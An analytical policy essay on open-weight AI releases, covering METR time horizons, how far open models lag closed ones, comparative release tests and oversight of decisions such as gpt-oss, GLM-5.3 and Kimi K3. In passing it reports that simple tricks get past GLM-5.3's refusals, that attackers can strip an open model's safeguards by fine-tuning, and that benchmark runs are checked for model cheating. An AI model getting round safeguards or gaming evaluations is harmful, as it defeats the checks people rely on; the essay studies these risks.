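METR's time horizon is probably the best-known measure of progress towards automated AI research. It is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish such tasks in minutes.

As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR has people and models attempt the same tasks and then fits a curve relating each model's success rate to the time people needed. A standard curve of this kind is

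p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b).

Here p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half on average, but it varies a lot from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded at about a third of tasks roughly that long, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

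The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have clear instructions, and a program can check the result. The people METR hires have about five years of relevant experience on average but don't know the project, so an eight-hour task is one that a new employee or freelancer could do in eight hours. Someone already working on the project might need much less time.

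By May 2026, these tasks were too easy to measure the best models well, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added harder tasks. They found that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

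METR's running list of results, which goes up to May 2026, includes few open models. The latest of these is Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025. DeepSeek V4 is not on the list, and Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came out later.

### Other measures

Software and research engineering benchmarks test narrower skills, and more open models have results on them. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work done through typed computer commands, against 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On FrontierSWE, which uses real software problems, Kimi K3 scored 81.2 against 86.6 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Developers ran most of these tests themselves. The tests also measure general programming, which is only part of research. PostTrainBench Lite, where an agent has to improve another model, is closer to a test of AI research ability.

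Paper replication, which OpenAI tested with PaperBench, covers more of the research process. But somebody else has already chosen the question and shown that the idea works, so replication gives little information about whether a model can choose promising research directions.

The most direct measure is how much faster researchers work with a model than without it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at this for a whole company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

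That figure applies to Anthropic, with its own models, staff and chips, so it can't be compared directly with an open model's score. To get a comparable score, a developer could randomly assign research tasks to people using either the candidate or the best existing open model, and compare how long they take. This would be slow and expensive, but it would measure the harm much more directly than a benchmark.

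| Measure | What it captures | Results for current open models |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Long, well-specified technical tasks | None in METR's list after Kimi K2 Thinking |
| Engineering benchmarks | Programming and experimental work | Kimi K3 has several, mostly on general programming |
| Paper replication | Turning a known idea into working experiments | Apparently none |
| Measured speed-up | Effect on real researchers | Apparently none |

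GLM-5.3 has a published cybersecurity comparison, and Mozilla gives a long-document retrieval score for DeepSeek V4-Pro, but neither result measures AI research ability. Even less evidence seems to be available for Muse Spark Open. A developer would probably have to test the baseline models itself.

Applying the test to AI research ability today would be feasible. METR says its usual process takes at least one to two weeks for each model. Its staff first try different software set-ups on a small group of tasks, then run the model six times on each task in a larger group and check for cheating. With an open model, they also need a provider that runs it reliably and doesn't keep the private test questions.

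### Can these tests measure research judgment?

All four measures could miss the most important ability if progress depends on choosing good questions. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has made models much better at coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but it is harder to use when nobody will know for months whether a research direction was good.

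Even the length of task a model can complete may be misleading when the work is messy. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend suggests.

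This is a serious problem for an absolute threshold, because a model with a 27-hour horizon might manage less than an hour of real research. It is a smaller problem for a comparison, because if messy work shortened every model's horizon by the same factor, the ratio between two models wouldn't change. But models trained heavily on coding benchmarks may lose more than others, so a comparison should include some tasks that need expert grading.

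### How far behind are open models?

Few open models have been tested on AI research, so one way to estimate their ability is to look at how far they trail closed models on other tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January. On its index, which combines many benchmarks, the average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

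Kimi K3 came out two months later. Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, a newsletter article, estimated the gap at perhaps three to five months. Mowshowitz guessed six months, and thought K3's benchmark scores probably overstated its ability, partly because Moonshot had reported them all at maximum effort. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open models took to match scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December, Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

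How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on the subject. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 was the best open model in cybersecurity and matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. The lag also depends on whether developers could have seen the questions. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks, but eight to ten months on private ones. A developer comparing AI research ability should therefore prefer private tests.

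An average lag may also hide large swings. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras and argue that a closed laboratory jumps ahead at the start of each. Other developers then work out how it did this and close the gap. Open models caught up with each era's first closed model in about half the time it took in the previous era. If this is right, the result of a comparison would depend a good deal on whether the candidate came out just after a jump.

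### What releasing a current closed model would add

Suppose that open models are four months behind on AI research, as they were on Epoch's general index, and that closed models' horizons double every 3.6 months. Today's best closed model then has a horizon

2^(4/3.6) ≈ 2.2

times as long as the best open model's. If the closed model's horizon is 27 hours, the best open model's is about 12.5 hours. Releasing the closed model's weights would raise the open frontier from 12.5 to 27 hours in a day.

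Mozilla gets a ratio of 1.74 from METR's data. Its estimate of the lag is slightly longer, at 4.4 months, so the lower ratio must come from slower growth. The figure matches a doubling time of 5.5 months:

2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74.

Mozilla gives doubling times of 3.9 and 5.5 months, labelled "open vs closed", so 5.5 months would be the doubling time for closed models. That is the right one to use if the best open model has just reached the level closed models were at 4.4 months ago, because the ratio then depends on how much closed models have improved since.

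The difference between 5.5 and 3.6 months probably comes from the data. Mozilla used METR's earlier set of tasks, while Kinniment and colleagues had harder tasks and newer models. Mozilla's open-model trend is also hard to rely on. METR had tested only a handful of open models. If both of Mozilla's trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap widened slightly between October 2025 and May 2026.

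The table shows how the ratio changes with the lag and the doubling time.

| Assumed lag | Where the estimate comes from | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 5.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 days | Raschka, for Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 4 months | Epoch AI, general index | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 4.4 months | Mozilla, time horizons | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 6 months | Mowshowitz, for Kimi K3 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
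| 6.5 months | Barry, cybersecurity | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| 9 months | *How far behind are open models?*, private benchmarks | 5.7 | 3.1 |

The ratio is therefore between 1.5 and 5.7, and 2.2 is a reasonable central guess. Most of the uncertainty comes from the lag. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A 10% error in the 3.6-month doubling time would change the ratio only to about 2.0 or 2.4.

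The horizons themselves were much less certain in this reanalysis. A systematic error in the estimates of how long people take could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. But such an error would affect the candidate and the baseline alike, so most of it would cancel out in their ratio. This gives the comparative test an advantage over a fixed threshold of, say, 40 hours.

Random error doesn't cancel as fully. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had too few long tasks to separate the best models. A model with 2.2 times that horizon would be at about 26 hours, well inside the interval. Giving both models the same tasks would help, as it does in biology, but the comparison would still need many more long tasks.

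Each doubling of the horizon may not represent the same increase in difficulty, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard for the models as tasks that take half an hour, but above that, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models' horizons are now well above half an hour, so a ratio of 2.2 probably represents a real difference in ability.

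### Would it count as a significant advance?

For AI research, a developer could express the margin in doublings of the time horizon. With a margin of half a doubling, a candidate could have a horizon up to about 1.4 times that of the best open model. A current closed model would fail the test under nearly any of the assumptions in the table. Ergo would probably pass, since it is 84 days behind Kimi K3.1 Pro on Raschka's measure and doesn't advance the frontier.

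The margin could also be a number of months. If open models are four months behind, releasing a closed model today gives people what they would otherwise get in four months. This is easier to understand than a ratio, but the same number of months represents more progress when AI is improving faster. Mowshowitz wrote of K3 that the gap was fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now". Cotra says time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, or one doubling about every seven months, a four-month lead meant a horizon about 1.5 times as long, compared with 2.2 times now.

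### Why this frontier can feed on itself

Releasing a model that is good at AI research makes it the baseline for later comparisons. Because the model can also help build its successor, releasing it means that the models that replace it as the baseline arrive sooner.

A simple calculation gives some idea of the size of this effect. Suppose a release brings the open frontier forward by four months, and that having the better model makes open developers work 10% faster during that time. They gain an extra 0.4 months of progress, so the next model arrives 0.4 months early. That model speeds up their work in turn, which gains another 0.04 months, and so on. If L is the number of months by which the release brings the frontier forward and s is the fractional speed-up, the total extra gain is

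L(s + s² + s³ + …) = Ls/(1 − s),

as long as s is below 1. With a speed-up of 10%, the total is about 0.44 months, which is small compared with the original four. With 50%, it is another four months. If s reaches 1, each step gains at least as much time as the one before, and the series no longer settles down.

Nobody has measured s, the benefit of having a model a few months better than the one available anyway, for open developers. The doubling of progress at Anthropic is not an estimate of s, because it compares the present with a much earlier period. The calculation also ignores computing power. A research assistant that produces ideas twice as fast may not help much if there are no spare chips to test them.

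If the new model is no better at research than existing ones, L and the feedback in this calculation are both zero. A good comparison would therefore detect this part of the risk, but not gains from distillation or from new methods published with the weights.

Published methods can spread quickly. Interconnects traces the spread of Gated DeltaNet, which researchers introduced in late 2024 to handle long texts with less computation. Moonshot built K3 on a related design, and by mid-2026 Alibaba and Nvidia had also used versions of the idea in their models. Moonshot says that this and other changes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 at turning computing power into capability. However, a company can publish a method without releasing weights, or release weights with little explanation of how it trained them, so withholding weights only partly prevents methods from spreading.

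Open models might also slow AI development. Dean Ball, the OpenAI employee who was fairly relaxed about K3's risks, calls them "inherently decelerationist". According to Interconnects, cheap open models reduce what closed developers can charge, leaving them less profit to spend on the next model and making investors less willing to fund it. Interconnects predicts that this effect will be real but too weak to stop OpenAI or Anthropic. A release could therefore help developers who are behind while slightly slowing those in front, and a comparison of research scores can't show which effect is larger.

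### Are open models the wrong concern?

danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, argues that the urgent danger is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that go on to do the same. On this view, current open models are not capable enough to start the process, and the companies that might try it with them don't have enough computing power. The leading laboratories' internal models are far ahead and probably pulling away, so governments should stop frontier development, which doesn't require a ban on open weights. danielms works for a company that serves open models and so has an interest in this conclusion, but much of the evidence supports it.

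Even the best public models, most of them closed, still struggle with research. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a trial in which Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work and concluded that they could "not yet" automate that work. An open model several months behind the best models is unlikely to be able to run an AI laboratory by itself.

The best open models are also further behind Anthropic's internal models than comparisons between public models suggest. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* uses a chart from METR's assessment to estimate that Anthropic's internal models were about 5 index points ahead of its public ones between late February and late September 2026. If those points are roughly comparable to Epoch's, where 8 points correspond to four months, the internal lead is about two and a half months. The best open models would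 then be about six and a half months behind what Anthropic's own researchers use, and the internal models' horizons would be about 3.5 times as long as the open models'.

The argument about computing power is weaker. The gap is large. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough estimate that AI companies use their models with 10,000 times as much compute as outsiders do. But Moonshot came within a few months of the frontier with far less computing power than its American rivals. Interconnects points out that catching up takes fewer resources than leading, so a company with too few chips to start recursive self-improvement may still be able to use a better open model to catch up faster.

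danielms is probably right about current open models, but this could change soon. If AI really has been responsible for most of a doubling in Anthropic's pace, and open models are six and a half months behind the ones its researchers used in October, open models of similar ability could arrive around the spring of 2027. Their users would still lack Anthropic's chips, data and in-house tools, and the date would be later if the gap is widening. Even so, it's close enough that developers should probably start collecting baseline scores now.

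The argument also doesn't cover a leading company that wants to release its own best model. The comparative test would matter most for such a release, because that model could be well ahead of anything people can already download. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Alexander sees the lag as useful because closed developers will meet new dangers first and have about six months to warn others and prepare. On the estimates above, releasing the best public closed model would cut that time from six and a half months to two and a half.

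The warning is useful only if the companies share what they find. Anthropic gave METR unusual access for its assessment but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

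## Who decides whether a model passes?

A developer holds most of the evidence about its own models, a general problem that METR encountered at Anthropic. When the developer also decides whether to release them, outsiders have to trust much of what it says. For gpt-oss, OpenAI chose the baseline models, ran the final comparison, interpreted the results and approved the release.

### The decision inside OpenAI

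Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from different parts of the company oversees the framework and recommends what safeguards a model needs. When OpenAI updated the framework in 2025, it explained that the group can recommend approving a deployment, running more tests or strengthening protections. The company's leadership makes the final decision and can reject the group's advice.

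The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above OpenAI's leadership. OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee in 2024, chaired by Zico Kolter, head of the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Company leaders brief it on safety evaluations for major releases. The committee, together with the full board, can delay a launch until OpenAI has dealt with safety concerns.

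| Group | Role | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues | Fine-tuned and tested gpt-oss | None under the framework |
| Safety Advisory Group | Reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss was below High | Recommends |
| OpenAI's leadership | Makes the final decision | Can accept or reject the group's advice |
| Safety and Security Committee | Oversees leadership's decisions | Can delay a launch, with the full board |
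| Outside reviewers | Recommended changes to the testing method | None |

The Safety Advisory Group's published conclusion covers only the absolute threshold. On the comparative question, OpenAI says "we believe" in the model card and does not name a group that reviewed the answer. This may only be wording. But unlike High capability, the comparison with open models had no written definition or procedure for applying one, so it is unclear who inside OpenAI could have ruled that gpt-oss failed the comparison, or what would have happened next.

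OpenAI also introduces the comparison with the words "Given our plan to release gpt-oss as open weights", so the plan came before the comparison. A bad result could still have changed the plan, but anyone who found a large lead over existing open models would have had to argue against a planned launch without a written rule to cite. Wallace and the study's other four authors are also listed as contributors in the model card. Their knowledge of OpenAI's training system probably improved the fine-tuning, but they were not independent of the project they were testing.

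When OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025, Sam Altman said the company needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. OpenAI does not mention the delay in the model card, so it is unclear whether the Safety Advisory Group, leadership or the board asked for it, and whether a particular result prompted it.

A delay can also change the result of the comparison. OpenAI's answer relied on Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, which both came out in July 2025. Whoever sets the launch date therefore has some influence over the baseline, even without changing the tests. This is true even if OpenAI waited for other reasons. A developer could avoid the problem by fixing in advance the date on which it will choose the baseline models, but it would then miss rivals that really did catch up after that date.

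The people involved may since have changed. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

### What the outside reviewers did

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its fine-tuning method. The reviewers saw an early draft of the paper by Wallace and colleagues, along with unpublished details of the training data and the software used in the tests. They also had an hour to question the researchers.

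The results the reviewers saw came from o4-mini, which OpenAI had fine-tuned as a trial. According to METR, OpenAI ran the gpt-oss experiments afterwards, taking the reviewers' recommendations into account. This order was sensible because the reviewers could still influence the experiments, but it also meant that they gave their advice before there were any gpt-oss results to approve or reject.

The reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI says it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked as highly urgent. These figures are hard to reconcile with METR's account that it made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. The other two reviewers would then have made five recommendations but marked six as urgent. Perhaps OpenAI merged or split some recommendations.

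In response to the review, OpenAI added training data in which o3 had deliberately put errors into biology protocols, switched to the latest version of the virology test, and added a new test of protocol troubleshooting. The new test matches TroubleshootingBench, where gpt-oss had its clearest lead over the other open models. So the reviewers probably helped produce the strongest evidence against OpenAI's conclusion about how gpt-oss compares with those models. OpenAI deserves some credit for running the test and publishing the result.

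OpenAI declined three urgent recommendations. One was to select the best of several attempts in every evaluation, which OpenAI expected to add little.

Another recommendation was to stop using ProtocolQA to decide whether a model had reached High, because it imperfectly covers the risks of real laboratory troubleshooting. OpenAI replied that ProtocolQA gave a safety signal that no other test provided, and that wider changes to its criteria were out of scope for this release. Without ProtocolQA, the case that gpt-oss was below High would have depended much more on TroubleshootingBench, which is small.

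The remaining recommendation was to measure what an attacker could do by combining open and closed models. OpenAI would have scored a closed model's refusals as zero, then substituted answers from a model that did not refuse. OpenAI declined because its closed models rarely refused the harmless stand-in questions, except those written with Gryphon Scientific, so it would have learned little about real malicious tasks.

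That is a fair objection to those particular tests, but the idea behind the recommendation is good. An attacker in 2025 could use ChatGPT for most of a project and needed an open model only for the questions ChatGPT refused. To find out what gpt-oss added, OpenAI could have tested ChatGPT with Kimi K2 answering the refused questions, then with gpt-oss answering them, and compared the combined scores. This would have come closer to measuring marginal risk than comparing the open models alone.

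### Reviewing a method and approving a release

METR says it did not evaluate the merits of releasing the weights. Under OpenAI's guidelines, recommendations had to concern catastrophic risk and either improve the fine-tuning or add tests. OpenAI also had to be able to carry them out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. A recommendation to postpone the release for six months, or to keep the weights closed, would not have qualified.

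METR also worked with OpenAI's assumptions about the attacker. Nobody asked it to consider, for example, a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and then publishes the new weights. OpenAI asked METR whether it had explained its thresholds clearly, but not whether they were justified. METR thought the explanation was unclear and considered its own urgent request for clear criteria only partly met, although OpenAI lists that request among those it implemented.

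METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its public account of the review. METR says its conclusions did not change, but it made one material edit at OpenAI's request. Its discussion of the criteria for High had mentioned differences between the draft and published versions of the paper, and METR removed that mention because OpenAI regards its drafts as confidential. Such confidentiality is ordinary in business, but the edit removed evidence on the point where METR was least satisfied.

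The comparison with other open models had even less outside checking. SecureBio found that OpenAI's model was ahead, but OpenAI based its conclusion on a later comparison that it ran itself.

METR suggests that developers publish their thresholds, or at least share them with outside reviewers, before running the tests. Developers could do the same with the margin in a comparative test. If METR or SecureBio had held a sealed copy of OpenAI's margin and list of baseline models, they could have confirmed afterwards that OpenAI kept to them, without revealing any hazardous test questions.

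OpenAI has since given some outsiders much better access. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, describes a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire work inside the company to examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. The pilot's rules cover disputes, conflicts of interest and what the assessors may publish. An assessor in that position could check a comparison with open models far more thoroughly than anyone can in a one-hour meeting, but would still have no veto over the release.

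### How later developers justified their releases

No standard procedure has followed from gpt-oss. The table compares it with three large open-weight releases from 2026.

| Model | Comparison with existing open models | AI research ability | Outside checking before the weights came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | Biology only, by OpenAI | Compared with OpenAI's closed models | Three reviewers of the method, plus SecureBio's own tests |
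| Kimi K3 | Cybersecurity, by two governments | Not part of the governments' assessment | The same government assessment |
| GLM-5.3 | Developer published cybersecurity scores | Developer published one relevant score | Security partners chosen by the developer |
| Muse Spark Open | None in the announcement's safety section | Not mentioned in that section | None mentioned in that section |

Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that Meta evaluated the model for the most severe risks under its own framework, found that it met the thresholds for release, and gave it extra safety training because the weights would be open. Meta was therefore using an absolute threshold and judging for itself whether the model met it. It put detailed results in the model card, but it released the weights before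 the full evaluation report, which it promised "soon". Outsiders can use that report to criticise the decision, but it comes too late for them to prevent a mistake.

Z.ai was more cautious with GLM-5.3, at least in cybersecurity. In August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). One expert told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly delayed an open release on safety grounds before.

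Z.ai gave selected partners early access to GLM-5.3 and planned to reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published the model's scores on two public cybersecurity benchmarks and released the weights after two weeks of evaluation with vetted security partners. Z.ai used the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with the model.

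Two weeks is long enough to find some problems, but testing can't stop a hostile user from removing the model's refusals with further training. The delay would have been more useful if Z.ai had been willing to cancel the release, or if software companies had used the time to find and fix flaws with the model's help. The partners may have done some of that work. But Z.ai chose them and set the timetable, so their involvement is only modest evidence that an independent judge would have agreed.

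Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), also includes a result relevant to AI research, a score on PostTrainBench. OpenAI used a "Lite" version of this benchmark for Astra. Z.ai ran the test itself, averaged three runs, and removed some of the original checks against cheating because it found that they flagged legitimate attempts. Removing them may have been reasonable, but it makes the score harder to compare with other developers' scores. Z.ai listed the score as a selling point, not as part of a safety case. Another developer could still use it as a rough baseline for a comparative test and rerun the benchmark on both models under the same conditions.

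### The best American model

Meta's description of Muse Spark Open as the most capable *US* open-weight model raises the question of which models belong in the baseline. Suppose the best Chinese open model scores 60 on some dangerous skill, the best American one scores 45, and a new American model scores 58. If a new model may score up to 5 points above the best model in the baseline, this one passes when the baseline includes all open models (a limit of 65) but fails when it includes only American ones (a limit of 50).

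The worldwide baseline is the right one for estimating harm, because an attacker can download a Chinese model as easily as an American one. Comparing a new model only with American ones would count as new some skills that attackers already had. A Chinese developer that compared its new model only with Chinese ones could make the same mistake if the best open model were American.

For benefits, a national baseline can make sense. A US government agency may be unwilling or unable to use a Chinese model, so the best American model is the best one available to it. A developer can therefore fairly use different baselines for harms and benefits if the two groups of users have different options. But the developer would need to explain this, and the marketing claim "most capable US open-weight model" doesn't. It is also unclear from that phrase whether Muse Spark Open was ahead of the Chinese models,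 although a company whose model led the world would probably have said so.

A developer using the comparative test also wants to show that its new model isn't a big advance, while wanting customers to think that it is. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, Altman called it the best open model in the world, but OpenAI wrote in the model card that it was no significant advance in biology. Both statements could be true, since one was about general usefulness and the other about a narrow set of skills. But outsiders should be wary when a developer compares its model with strong rivals in safety tests and with weak ones in advertising.

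### Assessment by a competitor

Anthropic published its own assessment of GLM-5.3 about a month after the weights came out. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model could build complete cyberattacks on its own and that Z.ai had released it without meaningful safeguards. In their view, this significantly increased what malicious actors could do, although defenders could benefit too.

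Anthropic has relevant expertise. It had already built Claude Mythos Preview, a model with abilities similar to GLM-5.3's, and limited access to it so that selected defenders could start fixing flaws first. It also had full access to GLM-5.3, as everyone did. But Anthropic sells closed models and loses revenue when customers switch to a free alternative. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026) notes that the dispute involves substantial commercial interests.

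This conflict of interest is a reason to check Anthropic's findings, and open weights make that unusually easy. Fasano and colleagues report that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had already tested the model and found it to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. So an evaluator that doesn't sell AI models supports at least part of Anthropic's conclusion. The conflict probably affects which models Anthropic examines and how it frames the results more than it affects the findings themselves. For example, Fasano and colleagues emphasise that simple tricks get past GLM-5.3's safeguards but failed against Claude's. This difference matters for people who use GLM-5.3 through a website, but less for a skilled attacker, who can remove an open model's safeguards.

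Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter, replied that more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to it. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of a known attack is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but victims often don't know which tools an attacker used, and a month is a short time to plan, carry out and trace a serious attack. Lambert is also a prominent supporter of open models, so he isn't a neutral judge either.

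### Government evaluators

The closest thing to an independent comparative test so far is the British and American governments' assessment of Kimi K3. Moonshot launched K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026, eleven days before the weights were due. On 23 July, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They found K3 better than GLM-5.2, which had been the most cyber-capable open model in June, both at developing exploits and at attacking a simulated company network. The best closed models were well ahead of K3.

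This outside comparison covered the right domain, used a sensible baseline, and came out four days before that deadline. It gave reason to think that K3 would advance the open-weight frontier in cybersecurity. But UK AISI and CAISI did not say whether the advance was significant or whether Moonshot should release the weights. Neither has authority over a Chinese company, and Moonshot released the weights on schedule.

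Limited access also weakened the assessment. The way Moonshot hosted K3 restricted which tests the evaluators could run, so they estimated its overall cyber ability from a single benchmark with 41 tasks. They could not fine-tune the model because they did not have its weights. By contrast, they could test versions of the American closed models with the safeguards turned off.

When governments wait for a model's weights to be released before testing it, their results arrive too late to affect the release. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI (2026) finished its assessment on 8 July, concluding that GLM-5.2 had probably been the most capable open-weight model at release. CAISI notes in the full assessment that Z.ai had reported no cybersecurity results. For three weeks, therefore, people could download the model without an official comparison of its cybersecurity capabilities. CAISI's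 assessment of GLM-5.3 also came out about three weeks after the weights.

These late assessments are still useful for the next release, because they establish F. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* does this for Britain, using a larger set of tests. AISI acknowledges that it probably underestimates the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to bring out their full ability. It also warns against drawing conclusions about skills other than cyber, so a developer that wanted a baseline for AI research would need another source.

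Government evaluators have less commercial interest in the answer than developers do, but they aren't entirely neutral. CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce and assesses Chinese products that compete with American ones. Working with Britain reduces the risk of bias a little, and publishing the methods reduces it more. The bigger problem is that evaluators can't require a developer to hand over weights or wait for the results before releasing them. A voluntary arrangement could work for American companies. UK AISI and CAISI produced a preliminary comparison only a week after K3's launch, so a few weeks with the weights should be enough for a better one.

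### The European exception for similar models

In the European Union, the comparison can determine whether a developer needs outside evaluators. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it normally have to bring in independent evaluators for their most powerful models, with an exception for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model".

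To use the exception, the developer must show that the new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error, and must know of no other difference that would increase the risk. The reference model must have either gone through the code's full risk assessment or been on the market before the code came out. The developer must also have no reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable, and must know enough about how that model works. A rival's open model may not qualify, because the developer can learn little from published weights about the training data or safety work behind them.

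This exception is stricter than the test OpenAI used for gpt-oss. The existing model must be acceptably safe as well as available. Comparable results on most benchmarks are not enough, so a clear lead like the one on TroubleshootingBench could be disqualifying. The weakness is that the developer makes the comparison that excuses it from outside evaluation. If it chooses an insensitive test, there may be no independent evaluator looking closely enough to notice. The exception would be safer if an outside evaluator had to confirm the comparison, which would be much less work than a full assessment.

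### The debate in Washington

In 2024, the NTIA advised the US government to monitor open-weight models but not restrict them yet. By 2026, the argument over these models was largely about China. *Red Lines* (2026), a think-tank report, describes advanced Chinese AI as a serious and growing threat to US national security. It counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable systems with open weights.

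American companies disagree about how to respond. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* presents this as a dispute between Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who wants more open American models, and Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, who favours caution. Each position suits the company's business. Nvidia sells the chips needed to run open models, so it gains customers when more organisations run their own. Anthropic would gain if its customers had fewer free alternatives. Either man could still be right, but neither company should judge which models are safe to release.

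OpenAI's position is more mixed, since it sells closed models but has also released open ones. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3 within days by warning about open models with cyber skills near the state of the art. Supporters of open models also have an argument that doesn't depend on sales. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, says the clearest reason for openness is to prevent a few companies from holding too much power. The same concern applies to who judges open models, because if a handful of closed developers could decide which ones were too dangerous, they would be deciding which competitors to allow.

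A US restriction could stop an American company from releasing a model far better than any Chinese open model, but it would not remove Chinese models that people have already downloaded or stop Chinese developers from publishing more. A law based on the comparative test would impose this limit while still allowing American developers to match their foreign rivals. To apply the test, the government would need to say which open model leads in each dangerous domain and how far a new model may exceed it. CAISI already does something like the first task for cybersecurity. Setting the margin means deciding how much risk the public should accept, and technical expertise doesn't give an evaluator the authority to decide that alone.

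## Does the test let the accepted ceiling rise with each release?

A small margin can add up over several releases. Once a developer publishes a model, it becomes part of the baseline, and the next candidate only has to stay close to it. The capability that developers accept in an open model could therefore rise a long way, even if no single release is a significant advance. How far it rises depends on the margin, d, and on what other developers release.

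### If no release may exceed the baseline

Suppose every developer uses only the comparative test, and let F₀ be the capability of the best open model at the start. With d = 0, a new model may equal the best existing one but not beat it. The ceiling therefore stays at F₀ however many models developers release.

In practice, the frontier could still rise. Users keep improving downloaded models, and if they raise the best one's score from 40 to 44, the test allows a developer to release a new model that already scores 44. Users can then improve that one too. Adversarial fine-tuning before release partly prevents this, because the candidate's tested score then includes some of the improvement users would make later.

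A composite baseline leaves another gap, because a candidate can tie every record and still be better overall than any existing model. This can no longer happen once a single model holds every record.

### If each release may exceed it by a margin

When every release uses the full margin, the frontier after n releases is

F_n = F₀ + nd.

The first release to reach a danger threshold T is number (T − F₀)/d, rounded up.

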